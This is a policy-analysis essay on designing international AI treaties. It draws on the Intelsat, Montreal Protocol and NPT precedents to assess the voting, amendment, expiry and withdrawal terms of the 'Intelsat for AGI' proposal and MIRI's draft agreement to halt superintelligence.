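The Intelsat bargain depended on both sides expecting American technological dominance to shrink. The Europeans were willing to wait because they expected to have more bargaining power later. The United States cared most about the early choice of satellite, so it took control while it made that choice and gave up later influence that it expected to lose anyway. It still tried to make the interim period as long as possible, which was easier because the interim terms stayed in force until new ones replaced them. They lasted eight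 and a half years.

AI could make the leading state expect its advantage to grow rather than shrink. Suppose that state would get 60 per cent of a technology's benefits if an agreement collapsed today. If it expects that share to fall to 35 per cent within five years, it has good reason to accept a new agreement that gives it 40 per cent. If AI instead raises the share to 90 per cent, the same offer is far worse than no agreement. An intelligence explosion could have this effect. Forethought accepts that the United States may be less willing to promise to give up influence later if it expects its dominance to grow.

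The allies have more to bargain with than they had in 1964. American AI developers depend on chips from Taiwan and chip-making machines from the Netherlands, whereas the United States needed no foreign technology for its satellites. But this advantage could disappear once the leader has enough chips to build AGI, or can make its own. A renegotiation started after that would depend on the leader's goodwill.

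Founders could change what happens if the talks fail. For example, a leader that starts with 60 per cent of the votes might lose five percentage points a year after a deadline until members reach a new agreement. If the talks dragged on, the leader would lose its majority within three years. The leader could ignore this rule if it controlled the AI systems, so the founders would need to back the rule with practical limits, such as dividing custody of the model weights. They could also require the project to stop training more capable models once the deadline passes, although a host government with all the data centres could defy that rule too.

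### The Montreal Protocol's quick and slow procedures

Members of the Montreal Protocol can tighten the limits on a chemical it already covers through an "adjustment". They try to reach consensus, but a two-thirds majority is enough if it includes majorities of both developed and developing countries. The adjustment then binds every member without national ratification. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

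This worked well for ozone-depleting chemicals. Between 1990 and 1999, members adjusted the Montreal Protocol five times and amended it four times, as scientists learned more and companies found substitutes. States could accept fast changes partly because everyone knew which chemicals the procedure covered.

The protocol had encouraged hydrofluorocarbons as substitutes, but they are greenhouse gases. They were not on the list because they do not damage the ozone layer. The quick procedure could only change the limits on listed substances, so dealing with this side effect, which the founders had not provided for, required an amendment. Governments first formally proposed one in 2009 and did not agree on one until the Kigali meeting of 2016.

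A technical annex to an AI treaty could have the same weakness. Members might be able to lower a computing threshold within months but need a full amendment to regulate a different training method. If the threshold pushed companies towards reinforcement learning, as Kaplan fears a limit on pretraining would, the treaty would add to a problem that members could not address through the quick procedure. Founders could let a supermajority add new measures to the annex if those measures served the treaty's stated aim. That would be more flexible, but states would be agreeing to rules before knowing what they would be, and many would want a right to object.

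### The Non-Proliferation Treaty's 25-year term

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, also began with a limited term. The first American and Soviet drafts had no end date. Onderco explains in *Networked Nonproliferation* that several of America's European allies objected. West Germany feared that the treaty would keep its industry from using modern technology. Italy's delegate warned against imprisoning future generations in an "iron corset" that might burst when circumstances changed. Italy proposed a fixed term that would renew automatically, with an easy exit at the end of each period, but the Soviets refused to make leaving easy. The final text set a term of 25 years from the treaty's entry into force in 1970, after which a majority of members would decide how long to extend it.

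This clause was weaker than an ordinary sunset clause. It let members extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods, but it did not give them the option of ending the treaty or require them to renegotiate its terms.

By 1995 the European allies had come to support a permanent treaty, partly because the United States had given them military assistance and security guarantees. Most of the opposition came from the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mainly developing countries. Critics proposed several alternatives meant to keep pressure on the nuclear powers, which had promised to pursue disarmament. Under a "green-light" rolling extension, members would have to vote for each new period. Under a "red-light" extension, each new period would begin unless members voted to stop it. A third option attached conditions to the extension.

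Canada collected signatures for indefinite extension and had at least 90 by the third week of the conference, just over half of the 179 members. Many states still wanted to avoid a divisive vote. According to the Acronym Institute, the conference president, Jayantha Dhanapala, therefore sought consensus that a majority supported indefinite extension. On 11 May the conference made the treaty permanent without a vote. In the same package, members agreed to strengthen the treaty's regular reviews and adopted a set of principles and objectives for disarmament.

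The non-nuclear states gave up strong pressure for much weaker pressure. A 25-year extension, which the Acronym Institute describes as the other likely outcome, would have brought the treaty up for renewal in 2020. Review conferences continue instead, but a final document needs unanimous approval, and members last agreed on one in 2010 (Jiji Press, *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document*, 2026). *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) attributes the failure of each conference since then, in 2015, 2022 and 2026, to deadlock over a single regional issue, which was Iran in 2026.

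Making the treaty permanent also had benefits. It has stayed in force despite three failed reviews. If it had needed renewal in 2020, a deadlock might have weakened the main legal barrier to new nuclear arsenals. Nobody can know how likely such a deadlock was, so it is unclear whether the members chose well in 1995. The case does show that a trial period can end in a permanent agreement with few changes to its terms, especially if the most powerful members prepare for the deadline and their opponents are divided.

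### Explicitly temporary commitments

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill argues that time limits with reauthorisation clauses should become normal for major new laws and institutions, because AGI could make commitments bind indefinitely. He cites Thomas Jefferson, who told James Madison that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. MacAskill thinks the case for time limits is strongest where people do not yet know enough to decide well, such as on the rights of AI systems and the use of resources in space. He suggests that this may also be true of the governance of an AGI project. He and Hadshar expect people to design a better lasting arrangement after more thought and with help from AGI.

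He gives 20 years as an example of a suitable period, but a lot could happen in that time during an intelligence explosion. He therefore suggests that a law could also expire in "subjective" time, after computers had done a certain amount of computation. Suppose a charter expires once the world has used 100 times as much computation as in the charter's first year, so that members meet sooner when the world is changing faster. If annual use stayed constant, the charter would last 100 years. If use doubled every year, it would expire in the seventh year, and if use grew tenfold every year, in the third.

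Somebody would have to measure that computation, and members might hide some of it to postpone the expiry date. The measure would also miss progress from better algorithms. A charter need not rely on this measure alone. It could expire after five years or after the set amount of computation, whichever came first.

A time limit also needs a safeguard in case the temporary board refuses to give up power. The founders could train the project's AI systems to stop obeying the board once its term expires. They would need to be confident that the systems were aligned, and to specify whom the systems should obey if members had not yet agreed on a new board.

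### A convention triggered by AI capabilities

MacAskill proposes a convention for governing an intelligence explosion that would start when AI reached a certain level of capability, not on a fixed date. In an unfinished note for Forethought, he suggests that governments could set this threshold in advance, using AI benchmarks, investment figures and economic statistics as guides, but that a panel of leading experts would decide when AI had crossed it. The US would then pause for one month, and other countries could send delegates during that time if they verifiably paused too and did nothing aggressive, such as stealing model weights.

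The delegates would draft treaties on issues that have little existing law. The treaties might cover limits on further AI development, new weapons of mass destruction, ownership of resources in space, the rights of digital beings, and ways to protect democracy once AI can replace soldiers and police. MacAskill proposes dealing with these issues together because many would become urgent at about the same time and affect one another.

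The threshold should come before any country has far more power than the rest, while others can still bargain with it by threatening to withhold essential equipment. It should also come late enough that political leaders take an intelligence explosion seriously and can use AI systems to help them think through the options. These requirements may conflict, because the AI progress that convinces leaders could also give one country a decisive lead.

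Past negotiations took far longer than a month. Intelsat's founders reached their interim agreement two years after Congress created Comsat, and the lasting agreement took four years from the start of talks. MacAskill replies that governments could do most of the drafting beforehand, as they often do for national constitutions, and could extend the convention. He accepts that the plan would fail if an intelligence explosion took only days or weeks, though he thinks this very unlikely. He also accepts that a country with a lead of only a few months might think it would lose too much by pausing for even one month.

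Enforcement is a more serious difficulty. MacAskill expects that the United States would probably still make the final decisions, since he doubts it would agree to anything else. If it soon became dominant, it could ignore the treaties. He answers that it might keep its promises anyway, and that the delegates could build in guarantees, such as requiring further development to go through an international collaboration. Those guarantees would have to take effect before the pause ended, because other countries might have no way to insist on them later.

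One reader of the note pointed out that the expert panel could also mistakenly declare an intelligence explosion because AI had passed a benchmark, even though progress remained ordinary. Governments might also wait for an explosion that never came and neglect dangers that grew gradually. The leading country would have a further reason to press for a late declaration, since its position would improve every month. A fixed date by which the convention must meet, even if AI has not crossed the threshold, would limit the harm from pressure and delay.

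MacAskill considers immediate regulation the strongest alternative to his plan. The two are compatible, and he thinks a planned convention would encourage more regulation before it took place.

### When expiry removes a safeguard

A treaty can expire while its members still need it. When the START treaty on American and Russian nuclear weapons ended in 2009, each side lost the ability to monitor the other's arsenal for more than a year, until New START came into force. New START itself expired in February 2026. At the NPT review that spring, negotiators deleted a direct call for the two countries to begin talks on a successor, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). A year's gap in an AI treaty could be more dangerous, because a developer might use that time to train a system that nobody could later contain.

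An approaching expiry date also creates problems. In the final year, members may start preparing for a race, for instance by buying chips to use as soon as the limits end. States that care least about the agreement can demand concessions for renewing it. In the 60-member example, any 21 states could threaten to close an inspectorate unless the others gave them money or exemptions.

One solution is to use the two kinds of rolling extension for different functions. A green-light rule suits bodies that hold dangerous power, such as the board of an AGI project, because such bodies should end if members cannot agree to continue them. Basic safeguards, such as inspections of large data centres, could have a red-light rule, so that they would continue unless a majority voted to stop them. A minority could not then end the inspections by refusing to renew them.

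Some scholars worry that any end date weakens a commitment, because states that know they will soon be free may invest little in the agreement. Koremenos replies that a permanent treaty may last only because its obligations are vague, and argues that the temporary coffee agreements probably demanded more of their members than the permanent convention against racial discrimination did. This argument is persuasive for agreements whose terms members can adjust every few years. It is less persuasive for a state that must close its own AI programme, since the state could not easily rebuild the programme if the agreement ended five years later. Such a state might reasonably ask for a longer term, or for a share of the model weights if members failed to renew.

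### When states can leave too easily

A right to leave protects members from a bad design, but it can also destroy a good safety agreement. The NPT lets a state withdraw with three months' notice if extraordinary events endanger its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. With AI, one departure could lead to others, because states still bound by the limits would fear falling behind the one that left.

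Longer notice would reduce this danger. Suppose a state would need six months to train a dangerous system after leaving. The other members would have nine months to respond with three months' notice, and 18 with a year's notice. The departing state would have to keep admitting inspectors during the notice period, though it could still prepare by building permitted data centres. Long notice need not put states off joining. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) argues that states are more likely to sign environmental treaties if the withdrawal clauses have relatively long notice periods. States may value protection against others' sudden departure as much as their own freedom to leave.

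Escape clauses can prevent some departures by giving members temporary exemptions from rules. Founders could exclude limits on dangerous training runs from these clauses, require the other members' approval for each exemption, limit it to a few months, and keep inspectors in place throughout.

The consequences of leaving a joint AGI project would vary greatly between members. A small state could withdraw its money and staff, but it would lose its vote while the project went on building systems that affected it. The state that hosted the data centres might be able to take the whole project with it. Intelsat's members could withdraw with three months' notice but still had to pay what they owed, including a share of future costs from existing contracts. An AGI project would need stricter terms for its host, and before any training began, the founders should settle who would keep the chips and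 the weights.

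## Testing two draft treaties against the criteria

Two published drafts contain enough detail to test against the criteria in the earlier sections. Under one, a group of states would build AGI together. Under the other, states would stop anyone from building superintelligence. The criteria come down to six questions:

- *Scope*: What may the body do, and how quickly can members replace a measure that no longer tracks the danger?
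- *Votes*: Which members can pass a decision alone, and which can block one?
- *Amendment*: Can a member that profits from a rule stop the others from changing it?
- *Deadlock*: What happens if members cannot agree by a deadline?
- *Exit*: Can a member leave, and what would it lose?
- *Enforcement*: What would hold the most powerful members to the rules?

A weak answer to one question matters less if the answer to another is strong. For example, an outdated threshold does little harm if members can change it within a month. The imaginary charter with 40 founders fails because its threshold becomes outdated and the two states that profit from it can veto any amendment.

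### The aims and terms of Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill wrote a plain-English treaty for Forethought in January 2026. It would create "Intelsat for AGI", named after the satellite organisation that began under an interim agreement. He expected many of the details to be wrong, but he wanted a plan concrete enough for people to criticise. He ranked his criteria in roughly this order:

1. The project is politically feasible.
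2. It has at least a short monopoly on developing AGI. It could then pause for a few months during an intelligence explosion, ban especially dangerous uses and protect the model weights more easily.
3. No single country ends up controlling superintelligence.
4. Countries outside the project benefit from it, so they have less reason to steal the weights or race.
5. The project avoids locking in major decisions where possible.

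He thinks most of the gains come from having a monopoly and from keeping the leading country from sliding into dictatorship.

The nine founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share sensitive intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the supply of chips. MacAskill leaves China out because he presumes that the United States would refuse to have it as a founder, but China could join later. He also leaves out Taiwan, to make Chinese membership more likely.

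The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to all countries "in good standing", meaning those that neither train frontier models without permission nor attack members. Half of that would be divided equally among those countries and half by population. The project would sell the last 23 per cent in stages to other countries, companies and individuals. Only countries could vote, in proportion to their equity.

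These shares would give most of the world very little influence. If nearly every country were in good standing, India, with more than a sixth of the world's people, would receive about one percentage point. MacAskill (2026) acknowledges that the arrangement is unjust to most people in *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, a repost of the same note. He thinks it may still be the best feasible option, because the United States would probably not accept less influence and might otherwise dominate AI alone.

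### Counting the votes

Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority. The United States could pass or block any of them alone, because the other shareholders would have only 48 points between them.

Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes. These decisions include choosing the company that develops the AGI, setting limits on the values it may have, releasing model weights, enforcing the project's rules and amending the treaty. If all 100 points of equity count, two thirds is 66.7 points, so the United States would need another 14.7. The other eight founders have 15 between them, so all nine together could just pass a major decision. If those eight held equal shares and one refused, the remaining founders would have only 65.1 points and would need help from other countries.

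But the draft does not specify whether shares without votes count towards the total. The answer determines how much the two-thirds rule restrains the United States:

| Shares left out of the count | Points that count | US share | Points the US needs from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 52.0 per cent | 14.7 |
| The 10 points for countries in good standing | 90 | 57.8 per cent | 8.0 |
| The 23 points for sale, if companies buy them all | 77 | 67.5 per cent | None |
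| Both of these | 67 | 77.6 per cent | None |

The case in the second row is possible because the treaty text lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership. A country in good standing that had not joined might therefore own shares but have no vote.

In the third row, the United States could pass every major decision alone. It would have this power even if companies bought only 22 of the 23 points, because 78 points would then count and 52 is exactly two thirds of 78. If unsold shares did not count either, the United States would start with 67.5 per cent of the vote and keep its two-thirds majority until other countries had bought more than one point.

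As a safeguard against this, MacAskill's summary of the plan also requires two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, to agree to major decisions. The United States would then have to persuade five other founders, however many shares companies bought. But the treaty text appended to the same note omits this condition and requires only two thirds of the vote share.

The omission matters most for amendments. With 67.5 per cent of the votes and no founders' rule, the United States could rewrite the treaty by itself. It could postpone the renegotiation, reclassify major decisions as ordinary ones, or remove the limits meant to prevent the AI from being loyal to a single country. The draft would then fail MacAskill's third criterion, although he clearly intended to restrain American power over the most important decisions.

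Drafters could repair this by putting the founders' rule in the treaty and fixing the total at 100 points. But any four founders could then block an amendment, and if the eight smaller founders had equal shares, four of them would hold only 7.5 points. They might use this veto to stop the United States from taking over, or to keep other countries from gaining more votes.

The United States could block any amendment under every version. Unlike under Intelsat's interim agreement, the US share would not shrink as new members joined, because they would buy shares already set aside for them. The need to win American support is a good reason to give the United States a large initial share, but it doesn't require that share to stay fixed.

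### The deadline and the computing threshold

The treaty would create an interim arrangement. Members would have to make lasting arrangements within five years of the project developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came sooner.

The draft sets no consequence for missing the deadline. The interim terms would probably continue, as Intelsat's did for about three years after members had hoped to replace them. The United States would keep its majority and have little reason to hurry, especially if its lead was growing. If members adopted the rule that cuts the leader's votes by five percentage points a year after a missed deadline, the United States would fall to 47 per cent in the first year. The prospect of losing its majority would give it a reason to negotiate on time, as long as it still obeyed the treaty.

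The start of the five years could also cause a dispute. If necessary, an expert committee would decide when AGI had arrived, but there is no rule for appointing its members. Appointments are not on the list of major decisions, so the United States might be able to choose the experts by simple majority. A committee that set a very high bar for AGI could postpone the renegotiation until 2045.

The computing threshold is much easier to change, because the project could adjust it as algorithms improved. Members could train a model with more than 10^27 operations outside the project only if the project approved and could verify that the model could not automate much AI research. The threshold would need to be adjustable because, by Kaplan's account, Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, and a fixed threshold of 10^27 would miss them.

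Changing the threshold is not on the list of major decisions either. If a simple majority is enough, the United States could lower the threshold quickly in an emergency, but it could also raise it to help an American company. Enforcing the rules, however, is a major decision, and the other shareholders could not reach two thirds without the United States. They therefore could not punish an American company for breaking the rules if Washington wanted to protect it.

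### Leaving the project and restraining its host

The appended text has no withdrawal clause. International law would therefore presume that members had no right to leave, so a founder that disliked the project might have to stay in it. Leaving anyway would be worse for a small member, which would lose its influence over the AGI, than for the United States, which would host half the computing power.

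MacAskill's summary includes two physical checks on the host. The leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches in the data centres, and the founders would divide custody of the encrypted model weights. But the treaty text contains neither, only the equal division of computing power between the United States and the other founders. In a footnote, MacAskill concedes that the United States might not accept kill switches. He suggests that each founder could instead own a fixed fraction of the chips, which would constrain the United States less.

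Without these checks, the other founders' main leverage would be their role in the chip supply chain. They could threaten to withhold equipment, or to sell it to China, if the United States took over the project, but that threat would weaken once the project had enough chips.

MacAskill has also become more hesitant about the whole idea since he wrote the note. He now thinks it more likely that a software-only intelligence explosion would be relatively muted, and that ordinary commercial incentives would solve alignment. If he is right, a monopoly would prevent less harm, so the risk of locking in American control would be harder to justify.

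### A draft agreement to halt superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty with the opposite aim. It comes from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. The treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence until developers could build it safely, which the team thinks could take decades. People could still use existing AI systems.

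The United States and China would lead the agreement, and other countries would join later. It would regulate training by the number of operations:

| Type of training | Rule |
|---|---|
| A run of up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| A run of between 10^22 and 10^24 | Inspectors from both the United States and China must approve it in writing |
| A run above 10^24 | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model above 10^23 | Banned |

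The upper limit is very low. A training run of that size would cost around $1 million, according to MIRI's explanation of the thresholds. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used about four times as many operations. The limit is a tenth of the European Union's threshold for regulating the most capable general-purpose models and a thousandth of MacAskill's threshold.

MIRI would rather limit what AI systems can do, but nobody can measure a system's abilities until after it is trained, when the system may already be dangerous. Nobody knows how many operations it would take to create superintelligence either, and MIRI acknowledges that even its low limit on operations is a gamble.

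The limit would also become outdated quickly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After two years, a run of 10^24 operations would produce a model as capable as one that needs 9 × 10^24 today. After a little more than four years, developers could match a current model at the upper limit with 10^22 operations, which would require no approval. A single invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, reduced the required operations about sevenfold.

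The agreement would therefore restrict research as well as training. Governments would ban work that made general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and monitored runs could use only approved techniques. This is a much broader mandate than inspecting large data centres. It would cover the work of thousands of researchers, and governments might interview them and track their employment.

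The plan is also physically limited because it would leave small groups of chips unmonitored. Only groups more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. A commenter on MIRI's explanation objected that superintelligence might need only 10^20 operations, which one H100 could perform in about 27 hours. No inspectorate could reliably prevent a computation that small. Scher and colleagues accept that ordinary computers might eventually become dangerous if algorithms kept improving, and that monitoring them would be morally undesirable even if possible.

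### Two governments with vetoes

An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its only initial members. Both would have to agree to any decision. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), published six months after the draft, keeps this rule.

A technical body under the Council would update definitions and thresholds, but either Council member could veto its changes. In an emergency, the body's director-general could immediately change the computing thresholds, the limit on groups of chips or the boundaries of forbidden research. For instance, if researchers found a way to train AI with much less computing power, the director-general could lower the limits that day. Emergency changes would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved them.

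The director-general's emergency power would extend to new kinds of research, whereas the Montreal Protocol's quick procedure covers only what its founders listed. But after a month, one government could restore an outdated threshold that suited its own companies. The draft does not specify whether the director-general could then reissue the same emergency change.

Amendments would also need only the Council's consent. Other countries could recommend changes, but the Council could ignore them, and any amendment it adopted would apply to everyone. Scher and colleagues argue that having few decision-makers makes the agreement more responsive, and two governments can usually agree faster than 190. But adding members to the Council would itself be a change to the agreement, so the United States and China could exclude everyone else for as long as they wished.

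Admitting more countries could make reform harder if each received a veto. Suppose members consider an amendment at five successive reviews, and each government independently has a 50 per cent chance of supporting it at each review. A council of two would have a 76 per cent chance of adopting it by the fifth review, while a council of five would have a 15 per cent chance. A larger council would therefore need a different voting rule.

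The Council would also have to approve challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites. Since both governments would have to consent, either could block an inspection on its own territory or a finding that it had broken the agreement. Compulsory abstention, which American officials once proposed for the UN, would solve the problem, but the draft does not include it.

Scher and colleagues partly compensate for these vetoes by letting the United States and China check each other directly. Each would use its own intelligence agencies and receive all the technical body's information. If either had credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence, it could act without the Council's prior permission, imposing sanctions or, as a last resort, launching cyber or military attacks on the facilities involved. The Council would review an attack afterwards, but the attacker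 could veto any finding against itself. Enforcement between the two countries would therefore depend more on deterrence than on law, as in nuclear arms control.

### Whether the halt could become permanent

The agreement would have no expiry date. A conference of all members would review it every three years but could not amend it. The United States or China could therefore keep the halt in place even if every other government wanted to end it.

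Scher and colleagues intend the halt to end when superintelligence is no longer catastrophically dangerous. They suggest that governments might wait until alignment researchers have a years-long record of success, experts agree that their methods work, and strong controls on misuse are in place. These conditions appear in the accompanying report but not in the treaty's articles on duration and amendment. One government could therefore claim that the conditions were met while the other demanded more evidence, without either breaking the treaty.

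The ban could also make that evidence harder to obtain, because some alignment methods may need testing on models more capable than the treaty allows. The technical body could permit larger runs for safety evaluations and other activities it considered safe, subject to a veto by either government. This exemption makes permanent suppression less likely if both governments are willing to use it.

Scher and colleagues answer the objection that a halt of decades is too long by arguing that nobody knows how difficult alignment will be. They accept that a five-year pause might greatly reduce the danger, but they want an agreement that could last much longer if necessary. Leaders could still choose to end it sooner. Requiring both powers to consent would also prevent one government from weakening the limits under short-term pressure. These are good reasons to make early relaxation difficult, but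 they don't explain why the agreement shouldn't set a date by which leaders must reconsider the halt.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, emphasises the harm of delay. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might lead to treatments for ageing and most diseases. In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 years if developers build it safely. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent.

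When Bostrom adds the option of waiting for safety to improve, the best delay is usually less than ten years. It becomes longer if the initial danger is very high and safety improves slowly. If the danger is extreme and research barely reduces it, the best choice in the model is never to build superintelligence. Bostrom considers only people alive today and leaves future generations for other work, so the model omits one of the main reasons to prevent extinction. Even so, the model shows that the right length for a halt depends on facts that governments would learn while the halt was in force. A treaty without a renewal date would make it easy for them to ignore those facts.

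Some critics fear the enforcement of a pause more than the delay. *AI pause will likely backfire* argues that the global institutions needed to enforce a pause would create an unacceptable risk of permanent tyranny. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers. They reply that the present race is more dangerous, because perhaps one to ten people would control an aligned superintelligence built by a private company. That comparison applies only if the company aligns the system, which they consider unlikely.

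They could add that a halt would delay the technology that MacAskill thinks could make tyranny permanent. While the agreement worked, most of its inspectors and soldiers would still be human and could change their minds or stop obeying. The halt might be very hard to reform and might prevent states from creating a better institution, but it would be unlikely to become literally permanent unless somebody broke it.

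### Whether the halt could collapse

A member could withdraw if extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests, the same test as in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It would have to give 12 months' notice, compared with three months under that treaty. During that year, it would have to remove or disable all its large groups of AI chips and its advanced chip-making equipment. After it left, other countries could still attack its facilities if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence.

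These terms would bind weak countries much more than strong ones. A small state that thought the agreement was badly designed would lose most of its AI infrastructure by leaving and gain almost nothing. If the United States or China refused to give up its chips, the other would have to either accept the refusal or attack a nuclear power. The withdrawal clause therefore gives countries that cannot vote on amendments little protection from a bad design, and it does little to keep the agreement from collapsing if the United States or China leaves.

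Scher and colleagues acknowledge that treaties with no expiry date can end suddenly. The United States left one, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, in 2019. They also acknowledge that leaders might one day fear a rival's secret project more than the consequences of ending the halt. Because the agreement would let countries keep their existing chips, a government that broke it might need little time to train a dangerous system. Destroying the chips and closing the factories that make them could extend that time to a decade or more, but people would lose the benefits of current AI.

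Governments could also make withdrawal harder. The United States and China could install kill switches in each other's data centres, or make chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. The draft leaves these measures as options. They would make the agreement less likely to collapse, but would also remove the last way to escape it if its amendment rule failed. It would be safer to add them after members had agreed on how to end the halt.

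Scher and colleagues also describe a gradual route to the full agreement. The United States and China would begin with joint promises and limited exchanges of information, then notify each other of large training runs and test verification methods, and finally accept binding limits. This would let them discover mistakes before the strictest rules took effect. But AI would keep improving in the meantime, which could make the planned thresholds obsolete before anyone signed them.

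### The two drafts compared

| Question | Intelsat for AGI | The agreement to halt superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Builds AGI and limits rivals; the project can adjust its 10^27 threshold | Bans training above 10^24 and restricts research; emergency changes last 30 days |
| Votes | The US alone passes ordinary decisions; major ones need two thirds | The US and China must agree |
| Amendment | The US can always block and might be able to pass alone | Either the US or China can block; other members have no vote |
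| Deadlock | No stated consequence if members miss the deadline for lasting terms | The halt continues without an expiry date |
| Exit | No withdrawal clause | 12 months' notice and the loss of large groups of AI chips |
| Enforcement | Kill switches and divided weights, but only in the summary | Mutual monitoring, sanctions and, as a last resort, force |
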